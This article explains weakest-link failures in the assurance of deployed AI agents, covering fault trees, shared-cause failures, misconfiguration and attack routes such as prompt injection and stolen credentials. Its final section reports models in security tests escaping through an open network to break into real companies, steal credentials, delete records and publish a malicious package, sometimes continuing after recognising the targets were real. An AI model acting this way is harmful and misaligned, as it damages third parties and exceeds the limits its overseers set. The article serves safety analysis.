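# Weakest-link failures in the assurance of deployed AI systems

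## Deployed AI systems and the case for their safety

A deployed AI system is an AI model together with everything that runs, feeds, restricts or monitors it in use, including the servers, the standing instructions, the software the model acts through, the passwords that software holds, and the people who operate the system. Many companies now deploy models as agents, which act through software tools over many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text. An agent may read a mailbox, query a database or pay out money, and whether it does so safely depends on many parts matching its builders' assumptions. A weakest-link failure happens when one such part, perhaps a wrong setting or a password that grants too much access, makes the whole system unsafe while the rest works as designed. Assurance is the work of showing in advance, with argument and evidence, that confidence in a system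 is justified.

### Safety as a property of a system

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) starts from hazards, the circumstances that can lead to harm, which lie in a system's environment. Public debate about AI safety mostly concerns the model itself, including what it can do, what it refuses and how it scores on tests. Bloomfield and Rushby draw on long experience with critical systems such as flight control. An autopilot that is harmless on a test bench may be dangerous in a particular airplane in bad weather. For this reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software solely in its role within a specific function of a specific airplane. The general quality of software still matters, as does the quality of the metal in a wing, and developers should review and test their code whatever its use.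 Bloomfield and Rushby find that most assurance of AI software concerns this general quality and leaves out the specific setting in which the software is used.

By one account, the safety assurance failures behind modern aircraft accidents lay in requirements that missed a real-world hazard. No accident came from a failure to check an implementation against its safety requirements. For instance, the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not dealt with the fault of a single sensor before the plane's fatal crashes.

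A related error is to draw the system's boundary too narrowly, around the "equipment" or, in AI, the "algorithm". Bloomfield and Rushby include people within the boundary, including members of the public who use a product in ways nobody planned. They also include the mechanism that delivers updates, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a security company's faulty update disabled millions of computers. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call safety work "downstream" when it assesses a system in its context of use, and "upstream" when it studies a general model apart from any one application, as work on the largest models typically does.

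Researchers disagree about how far this point extends. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply it to misuse. In their example, a model asked to draft a phishing email is given only an ordinary request to write a message asking someone to open a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model cannot access, so the only way to make the model refuse phishing is to make it refuse email. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, and they expect the argument to be weaker for accidents. Cullen O'Keefe replied, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), that some interventions do belong at the model level and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Bloomfield and Rushby's *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, calling the alignment of opaque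 models intractable and urging developers to focus on the surrounding system.

Measurements favour O'Keefe's position over the more sweeping one. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same few file tools in a simulated office. A scripted user led each model from harmless edits to a risky one, and the researchers counted a failure only when a file ended in an unsafe state that they had defined beforehand. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, also mattered. A different harness lowered the rate for GPT-5.3 to 3.8%, though it also suppressed some of the harmless work. A well-trained model therefore provides real protection, but a deployed system needs other protections as well.

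### The layers of a deployed agent

Bisconti and colleagues write an agentic system as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment. At turn t the environment is in state s_t, which consists of the current files, database rows and messages. The harness builds an observation o_t from that state and the history so far, and passes it to the model. The model returns text and may request an action a_t. The harness checks the request against its rules and either blocks it or carries it out, in which case the environment may move to a new state s_{t+1}. Then the loop repeats. Because every action goes through the harness, a model without permission to write files cannot cause the failures that a model with that permission can.

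Each of the three letters covers several layers. The lowest are the model's trained weights and the serving software, which loads the weights onto processors, accepts requests and returns output, usually for many users at once. The next layer is the system prompt, a standing text that the operator places ahead of each user's message to set the model's role and rules. The model processes this prompt as text, like the rest of its input, so the prompt influences the model's behavior but doesn't guarantee that it follows the rules.

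An input filter screens material before it reaches the model, often for prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in content the agent will process. An output filter scans what the model produces before anyone receives it. Many filters are themselves small AI models with their own error rates.

The harness holds the list of permitted actions, the rules for carrying them out and the agent's memory. It may run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep whatever runs inside from reaching other systems. To act on a database or a payment service, the harness also needs credentials, the secret keys or tokens that prove its identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from four other countries, warns that an attacker who steals such credentials can act under the agent's name and leave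 records that look legitimate.

Connectors, many of them written by third parties, link the harness to outside data and services. Data flows both ways through a connector, so a tool can send arbitrary text back into the model's input. Some tools also load new software packages while running. Logs record what happened and monitors are meant to detect problems, but both can miss what a tool does outside the area they cover.

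The last part of the system is its operators, the staff who choose the settings, approve risky actions and answer alarms. Their attention varies. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that users faced with dozens of approval prompts sometimes stop paying attention to them. The company divides an agent into four components (model, harness, tools and environment) and acknowledges that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

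### Properties, safeguards, assumptions and cases

Suppose a company's software writes emails to customers and must not reveal payment-card numbers. A safety property is a stated condition that the deployed system must always meet, here "no outgoing email contains a card number". A safeguard is any component meant to keep a safety property true, such as a filter that blocks messages containing card numbers. An assumption is a claim that a safety argument relies on without proving, such as "every outgoing message passes through the filter". If a forgotten second mail server sends messages that bypass the filter, the property can fail even though the filter works perfectly.

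Safeguards differ in when they act. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, sort those outside the model into four kinds:

- preventive safeguards, which stop an action before it happens, such as a permission check;
- detective safeguards, such as a log or an anomaly detector, which notice trouble during or after the action;
- corrective safeguards, which respond once something has noticed it, for instance by undoing a change or ending the session;
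- structural safeguards, such as a sandbox or a restricted network, which limit what is possible whatever the model does.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a system built on AI needs safeguards outside the model. Assurance of the model itself is weak because nobody yet understands in detail how a learned model works. They usually propose a guard, a simpler component that checks the model's behaviour at runtime and that engineers can assure strongly.

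An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The field's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), builds on claims supported by argument and evidence. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. In the email example, the claim is the safety property itself, that no card number gets out. The argument is that all mail passes through the filter and the filter blocks every card number. The evidence might be a test in which staff sent messages containing card numbers and the filter stopped them all. That test supports the step that the filter blocks every card number, but not the step that all mail passes through it.

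Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, require every branch of a finished argument to end in evidence, an assumption or a risk that someone has knowingly accepted. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, treat assumptions as part of a safety case's scope, the conditions under which it holds. In their sketch of a case for a large general model, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software. Once progress uses up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

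Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting goals, and operators had to argue that they had met them. Critics object that there is little hard evidence that the method works, and that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. The method does at least require its users to write down their assumptions.

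### An example: the support agent

Consider a British retailer whose customer-support agent reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. The retailer runs a downloadable model on its own servers, so a record does not leave the company merely because the model reads it. The agent has two safety properties:

- The records property: no customer record leaves the company.
- The refund property: the company pays no refund above 50 pounds without a person's approval.

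Both need to be made more precise before anyone can test them. Telling customers about their own orders does not count as a breach. The 50-pound limit applies to the total refunded on one order, so two refunds of 30 pounds need approval just as one of 60 does. When a request would take the total over the limit, the harness holds the payment and sends the request to a member of staff, the approver.

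| Component | What the records property assumes | What the refund property assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Model and serving software | The model gives customers only their own order details, even when an email contains instructions to do otherwise; the serving software never mixes two conversations | The reason that the model writes for the approver is true |
| System prompt | The live version contains the rule against disclosing other customers' details | Nothing: the prompt repeats the limit, but the harness applies it |
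| Input and output filters | The output filter scans every reply and blocks other customers' data instead of only logging it | Nothing |
| Harness and sandbox | Replies go only to the address that wrote in; the servers can reach nothing outside except the mail and payment services | The limit stands at 50 pounds per order, and no payment above it goes out while approval is pending |
| Tool credentials | The database key reads one order at a time and cannot export the whole table | The agent's payment key cannot take an order's refunds above 50 pounds without a recorded approval |
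| Outside connectors | The mail and database connectors pass data to no third party and contain no known flaw that the company has left unfixed | The payment connector pays the stated sum, once |
| Logs and monitors | The logs, which hold copies of customer records, stay on the company's servers | The agent cannot write an approval into the log |
| Operators | Nobody copies records into outside tools or loosens a setting without review | The approver reads each request and shares the approval login with nobody |

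Some of these assumptions back each other up. The harness and the payment key both enforce the refund limit, so an oversized request from the model gets through only if both fail. Engineers call a combination of failures that breaks a property a minimal cut set if every failure in it is necessary. Other assumptions have no backup. If the logs go to an outside storage service, customer records leave the company however well the filters work.

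The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical scenario in which a similar agent could fail even if the model does not misbehave. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, then adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over that component. The agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

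If the retailer's model achieved a perfect score on every safety test its developer runs, the score would bear on only two of the fourteen assumptions in the table, those about what the model writes. The other twelve concern matters like a filter's mode, a key's permissions, a connector's code or an approver's attention, which testers cannot check by questioning the model. The score is weak evidence even for the first two, because testers usually examine a model outside the harness in which it will run. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark covering 14 combinations of model and harness, found that the ranking of models by safety can change substantially from one harness to another. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to the same models with and without five scientific harnesses. An automated attack that rephrases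 each request based on earlier answers succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 2% of requests without a harness and on 38% to 60% with one. One of the five harnesses had the opposite effect on the older GPT-5.2, cutting the attack's success rate by 20 percentage points. Lee and colleagues ran the attack once per combination and cannot yet tell which part of a harness causes these changes.

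## What makes a component the weakest link

The weakest link of a deployed system is the single point of failure that is most likely to fail, or easiest for an attacker to defeat. A single point of failure is any component or assumption whose failure alone breaks the safety property, however unlikely that failure is. A system can have many single points of failure. A component that fails often but has a working backup is not one, so it cannot be the weakest link.

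In a common-cause failure, supposedly separate components fail for one shared reason. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another to fail. Either could happen to the two safeguards on the retailer's 50-pound refund limit, the harness and the payment key. If both read the limit from one settings file and someone types 500 instead of 50, both fail from a common cause. The failure cascades if an attacker takes over the harness, finds the approver's password stored there, and uses it to record a false approval, which the payment key will accept. Separate settings files would not prevent this cascade.

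A component can be a single point of failure for one property and irrelevant to another. Sending the agent's logs to an outside storage service breaks the records property but has no effect on refunds. *When Good Components Go Bad* (Abate, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2018) describes a program in which one component reads requests and another processes them and writes the output. The program should write only in response to requests it has received, and it should write only valid data. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the reading component can break the first property but not the second. A flaw in the processing component can break both, so Abate and colleagues identify it as the single point of failure for both.

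### Series and parallel structures

Components are in series when the property needs all of them to work, and in parallel when any one of them is enough. If the components fail independently with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the property fails with probability

- 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) in series;
- p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ in parallel.

Two components that each fail 1% of the time give a failure rate of 1.99% in series and 0.01% in parallel. Defence in depth, the use of several safeguards that must all fail before harm occurs, relies on the parallel formula.

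Two components can be in parallel for one purpose and in series for another. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes two valves on parallel pipes. Fuel still flows if one valve sticks shut, but if one sticks open, nobody can stop the flow. The example system has about an 8 in 10,000 chance of failing over two cycles of opening and closing, almost entirely because a valve might not close. Two output filters on the retailer's emails work similarly. A customer record gets out only if both filters miss it, but a false alarm from either one blocks a harmless reply.

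### A fault tree for the refund limit

Most systems mix the two structures, and engineers use a fault tree to show where each one occurs. Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and identifies its immediate causes, then the causes of those, in small steps. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

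Here is a small tree for the refund property, assuming that the harness and the payment key share a settings file. Customers ask for large refunds every day, so an oversized request is a given in the tree.

- Top event: more than 50 pounds goes out on one order without a person's approval (OR)
  - S: someone other than the approver uses the approval login
  - Both safeguards let the payment through (AND)
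    - The harness releases the payment (OR)
      - H: a bug makes the harness add up refunds wrongly
      - G: the shared settings file gives the wrong limit
    - The payment key allows the payment (OR)
      - K: the payment service has given the key unlimited refund rights
      - G: the shared settings file gives the wrong limit

To find the minimal cut sets, the combinations of basic events that produce the top event with none to spare, the analyst writes the tree as algebra, with a plus sign for "or" and a product for "and":

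1. The tree as drawn is T = S + (H + G)(K + G).
2. Multiplying out the brackets gives T = S + HK + HG + GK + GG.
3. "G and G" is the same event as G, so T = S + HK + HG + GK + G.
4. HG and GK both contain G, which is sufficient by itself, so they drop out. This leaves T = S + G + HK.

The minimal cut sets are {S}, {G} and {H, K}. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* notes that a minimal cut set of size one represents a single point of failure, so the approval login and the settings file are each one. The harness's arithmetic and the key's rights back each other up.

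The result depends on the analyst noticing that G appears twice. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if one event has two names, a single failure will show up in the calculation as a double one. If the analyst had written G₁ under the harness and G₂ under the key, the algebra would have produced four pairs instead of {G} and {H, K}, and the settings file would not have appeared as a single point of failure.

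Suppose the monthly probabilities are 0.1% for S, 0.5% for G, and 1% each for H and K. Because these are small, multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding the results gives the approximate chance of the top event: 0.1% + 0.5% + (1% × 1%) = 0.61%. The settings file accounts for 82% of this total and is the weakest link for random failures, even though H and K are each twice as likely as G. Halving the chance of a wrong settings file would lower the total to 0.36%, while making the key's rights perfect would lower it only to 0.60%.

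To keep the refund property true, the retailer must protect the login, the settings file and at least one of H and K. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the term path set for a group of events whose absence guarantees safety, and here the minimal path sets are {S, G, H} and {S, G, K}. Some AI security research uses "cut set" to mean a path set, the opposite of its meaning here. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines a scenario in which hidden instructions cause many agents to destroy data. There a "cut" is a set of conditions that defenders can block to stop every route to the harm. All the routes share six conditions, including that the harness grants the destructive action and that recovery fails, so blocking any one of the six is enough. A defender who cannot be sure of blocking any of them must instead block two or three of the ways the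 attack spreads.

### Random failures

A pure series system shows how much a weak link matters when failures occur at random. The table gives the chance that at least one of ten independent components fails.

| Ten components in series | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 5% | 5.85% |
| Nine at 0.05%, one at 5% | 5.43% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 2.5% | 3.37% |
| All ten at 1% | 9.56% |

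Halving the failure rate of the one weak component helps almost six times as much as halving the rates of all nine others. Those nine still matter a little, since the system would fail 0.90% of the time even with a perfect tenth component. The system in the last row is the least safe of the four, although it has no weakest link. A team that looked only for its worst component would find nothing unusual, even though the system fails almost one time in ten.

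Uneven systems like the one in the first row seem to be common in aerospace and similar fields. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the probability of the top event. The contributions tended to fall into groups that differed by factors of ten or more, so imprecise data generally did not change the ranking. That is encouraging for anyone who has to estimate the chance of a wrong setting or a leaked password by judgement. The evidence is weaker for AI systems than for rockets, because the analyses could draw on records of how often pumps and valves had failed.

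The cause of a past incident need not be the weakest link. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) separates the usual question for a fault tree, what can go wrong, from why something did go wrong, and shows how minimal cut sets can also help answer the second question. If a thief used the retailer's approval login in March, the theft caused that incident, but the settings file would still be the more likely source of the next random failure.

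### Attackers

An attacker does not wait for a component to fail by chance. If defeating a set of components costs the sum of defeating each one, an attacker who knows the costs will choose the cheapest minimal cut set. Suppose it costs 2,000 pounds to obtain the approval login, 10,000 to alter the settings file, 500 to exploit the bug in the harness and 3,000 to extend the key's rights. The three routes then cost:

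- 2,000 pounds through {S};
- 10,000 pounds through {G};
- 3,500 pounds through {H, K}.

The attacker targets the login, which is the weakest link for attacks, although the settings file was the weakest link for random failures. Ten times more protection for the settings file would not raise the cost of the attack. The harness bug is the cheapest item, but it is useless to the attacker without the key.

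Better protection for the login helps only until the login costs an attacker 3,500 pounds to obtain. Above that price, the attacker switches to the harness and the key, which together are the cheapest route even though neither is a single point of failure. Further spending on the login then gains nothing until the retailer has also strengthened that pair.

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes this movement from one weak point to the next in British payment-card fraud. After banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell. Criminals then used cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud on purchases without the card present rose much more than the banks had forecast.

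In their model, a defender faces 25 threats and knows the price of each defence, but is unsure which attack is cheapest. The attacker knows which is cheapest and attacks only when it is profitable. If the defender must choose all its defences at the start, the best number is 11 with no uncertainty, 12 with moderate uncertainty and none with high uncertainty. If it can add defences in later rounds, a moderately uncertain defender does best by starting with nine and adding more as attacks reveal the remaining weak links. It then suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but its return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%.

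The model assumes that each attack causes a loss of only 25,000 dollars on an asset worth a million, and Böhme and Moore note that it leaves out costs to the public. Waiting for attackers to find the weak link is harder to justify for a retailer whose customers would bear much of the harm from a leak and could not undo it.

Real attackers also have limited time and information. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that the large initial effort of developing an attack discourages criminals from exploiting every flaw they could. Their evidence from two million attack signatures indicates that attackers who target many victims prefer to exploit one flaw per software version. This fits the assumption that attackers look for an easy route, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who has singled out one company and is willing to spend more time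 and money.

### Repeated runs

A failure that is very unlikely on a single run can become likely over many runs. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 9.5% over 1,000 runs, 63% over 10,000, and 99.3% over 50,000. To keep it below 1% over 10,000 runs, p must be no more than about one in a million.

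Repetition can change which component is the weakest link. Suppose the retailer's model puts another customer's details into one reply in 10,000, and the retailer sends 10,000 replies a month with no output filter. The chance of at least one leak in a month is then 63%, which makes the model a weaker link than a log setting with a 5% chance of being wrong. An output filter that misses 1% of such replies would cut the monthly chance of a leak to about 1%, provided its miss rate is no higher on the model's actual mistakes than on other cases.

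The formula does not apply to every fault. A log setting stays right or wrong on every run until someone changes it. The number of runs does not affect the 5% chance that the setting is wrong, but it does affect how many records leak if it is. Attackers can choose the number of attempts. A trick that works 1% of the time, independently on each try, has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

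### Shared causes

The parallel formula assumes that safeguards fail independently. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures has a cause that disables all the components together. For two components that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If two components each fail 1% of the time and share no causes of failure, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each component's failures have a shared cause, both fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. Shared failures account for 0.1% and coincidences for 0.0081%.

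Shared causes of failure have a larger effect when there are more components. Stamatelatos and colleagues take three components that each fail one time in a thousand. If the components were independent, all three would fail together one time in a billion. If just 1% of the failures have a shared cause, all three fail together one time in 100,000. Their examples of shared causes include several valves installed backwards and never tested, and several left in the wrong position after maintenance. They call very low results, such as one in a billion, "fictitious", because the analyst has generally missed a more likely way for the system to fail.

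*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* makes the case for combining AI safety techniques with similar arithmetic.

The 2025 paper compares a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent and all must fail before harm occurs, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. But under the beta-factor model, if a tenth of each technique's failures have a cause common to all ten, the chance of harm is 10% × 10%, or 1%, no better than with the single technique. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would not reduce that risk.

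Measurements on AI safeguards confirm that shared failures can be frequent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four AI judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules that check an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 0.46, so nearly half of each judge's misses would have a shared cause.

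Pairing a judge with the rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also found that a component's own score is a poor guide to its value as a backup. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

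Yang's data showed no clear link between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, but this does not establish that the two are independent. The test also did not include an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems and databases, because they did not cover those areas.

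Safeguards may fail together because the cases are hard, rather than because the safeguards are alike. An action that looks harmless to one judge will often look harmless to another, even if different companies built them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that, among defences protecting the same model, the difficulty of eliciting each harmful behaviour from the undefended model explained 71% of the association between the defences' failures. The researchers had expected the model itself to be the explanation. Yang put the share due to difficulty at 32% to 62%, depending on the method. If difficulty is an important cause, β for a pair of safeguards rises with the proportion of hard cases, and an attacker can choose to send only hard ones.

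### When a system is only as safe as its weakest link

The familiar saying can be set out as an argument:

1. The safety property holds only while every component in a certain group works.
2. One component in the group is easier to defeat than any other component or combination that would break the property.
3. Whatever threatens the system always acts through that component.
4. Therefore the system is exactly as safe as that component, and strengthening any other gains nothing.

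The first premise alone supports only the weaker conclusion that the system is no safer than its weakest link. This holds for both accidents and attacks, whether or not the failures are independent, because the property fails whenever the weakest link does. The full conclusion also needs the other two premises. An attacker who knows the costs satisfies the third, but random failures do not, which is why nine fairly reliable components raised the failure rate from 5% to 5.85% in the earlier example.

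A parallel structure does not satisfy the first premise. Two independent safeguards that fail 10% and 1% of the time fail together 0.1% of the time, so the pair fails less often than the better safeguard alone. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the structure and the threat.

| Structure | Random failures | Attacker who knows the costs |
|---|---|---|
| Series | At least as likely to fail as the weakest link, and usually more so | Exactly as costly to defeat as the weakest link |
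| Parallel, no shared cause | Less likely to fail than the best component | As costly as defeating every component |
| Parallel, with a shared cause | At least as likely to fail as the shared cause is to occur | No more costly than triggering the shared cause |
| Mixed | Roughly the sum of the chances of the minimal cut sets, when these are small | As costly as the cheapest minimal cut set |

The saying holds for attacks on the retailer's refund limit as long as the approval login is the cheapest way in. Once the login costs more than 3,500 pounds to obtain, the second premise fails, because getting in through the harness and the key together is cheaper than getting in through any single component.

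## Misconfiguration

A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what the safety argument assumes, in software that otherwise works as designed. If someone types 500 instead of 50 into the retailer's settings file, the harness and the payment key both apply the number correctly, and the company pays out 300 pounds without anyone's approval. A software flaw is a fault in the code, such as a harness that adds up refunds wrongly even though the file contains the right number. A design error is a fault in what the designers intended. If they had applied the limit to each payment instead of each order, the file and the code could both match the plan, and a customer could still collect 60 pounds in two payments of 30.

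A wrong setting may take only seconds to correct, unlike a flaw that programmers have to repair or a design error that designers have to rethink. But it is hard to notice, because the software runs normally and the developer's tests before release may have used different settings from the live system.

### How settings come to be wrong

Most settings are defaults that come with the software and stay in force until somebody changes them. If the default lets a machine connect to any outside address, every new machine can do so until an administrator restricts it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive in which the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This makes a forgotten setting easier to notice, because people complain when a connection they need is blocked but have no reason to complain when one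 is left open.

A setting can also be right when it is approved and wrong later. Staff may loosen a rule to fix an urgent problem and forget to restore it. The outside world may also change. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks before release, warns that a made-up company name in a test scenario may later match a newly registered website. Faults also build up in systems that many people edit. In spring 2026 Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, and it traced the mistake to several misconfigurations in its training software. Anthropic tries to avoid such training because it could teach a model to hide how it reached an answer.

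When one organisation supplies an environment and another runs a model in it, the two may have different beliefs about how the environment is configured. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and its customers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. The evaluations typically had internet access, and the two sides had different expectations of how the tests would run. An open connection that the supplier intended can therefore be a misconfiguration under the customer's safety argument.

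Finally, an operator may write "you have no internet access" in a prompt and treat it as a restriction, although the sentence does not close any connection. If the network is open, the sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated ones. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, although a model may not follow it.

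### The open network at Irregular

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have used Irregular's test environments. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. The developer wants to know how dangerous the model could be as a hacker, so it switches off the filters that would block hacking in the released product. The test is safe only if the model attacks nothing outside the simulated network.

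On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited software flaws to get out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs. In all of them, Anthropic had told the model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about.

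Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while assembling records for an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

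| Model | Runs | Consequences | How the model behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into third parties' systems | It did so after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It took credentials from a real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognised in every run that the company was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's live database | It kept describing its surroundings as simulated, and was preparing another package when the session timed out |
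| Internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Mythos 5 put its package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python software comes from. PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes that the 15 systems that installed it all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, which limited the harm, but ordinary developers could have installed it too.

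A name overlap also contributed to the incident with Opus 4.7. Irregular had designed a scenario about a malicious employee at a medium-sized company, and the name it invented for the company matched a real website. Its usual check for such overlaps had missed the site, which was not widely known. Irregular gave the models the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed there. In a few runs they went to the real site, which lacked several common protections.

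Irregular attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July report. In that report, each of the three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one depended on a shared name. The shared name explains why some models chose a particular victim, but all three incidents required the open network.

By the end of August Anthropic acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It said it had lacked explicit limits in the prompt, a procedure for verifying that a sandbox was closed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. Any one of these could have backed up the network setting if it had worked. Without them, the only remaining protection was the model's own decision to stop. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a monitor would have had plenty of time to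 raise an alarm.

### The other companies' disclosures

Several developers used the same supplier, so the open network was a common cause of failure across companies that otherwise run separate safety programmes. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target, and had found and used credentials for running the site. OpenAI, too, had told its models that they had no internet access. Irregular identified no effects beyond the site's own data.

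Meta followed in the same week, when Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that its Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an unnamed outside service. Meta's spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", whereas Anthropic had described a misunderstanding between itself and its partner. The two companies assigned responsibility for the shared environment differently, though both were describing the same open connection.

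In May, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during another capture-the-flag exercise in which a fictional company shared a real one's name. Sabin reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said that the model stopped each time it recognised a real company. Irregular informed Google of the incidents in late July. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, confirmed them on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about them.

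According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google had seen no need for public disclosure because the model had done no harm. Google compared the events to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the owner. It also ruled out misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, and Adkins said that the model had "acted appropriately". RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing late and for dismissing a deeper problem too quickly.

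The comparison with a bug bounty is weak because bug bounty researchers act on the owner's invitation, while the three companies learned of Gemini's visits afterwards. Stopping limited the damage, but the model had already entered a real system, which the test was supposed to prevent. Three stops also don't show that a model will stop reliably. When Anthropic restarted its internal research model from points in the record before it stopped, the model continued its attack in most of the new runs.

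### Operational failure or model failure

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access.
2. Good test environments contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one.
3. The models therefore took real systems for simulated ones, and arguably had reason to.
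4. Attacking simulated systems was the task.

A month later the company described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment failures. The alignment failures were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic also withdrew the third step of its July argument, in which it had inferred what the models believed from what they wrote about their beliefs. It now considers that inference too strong.

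The evidence against the third step is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the output of each action in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as real. The model could recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while pursuing the flag.

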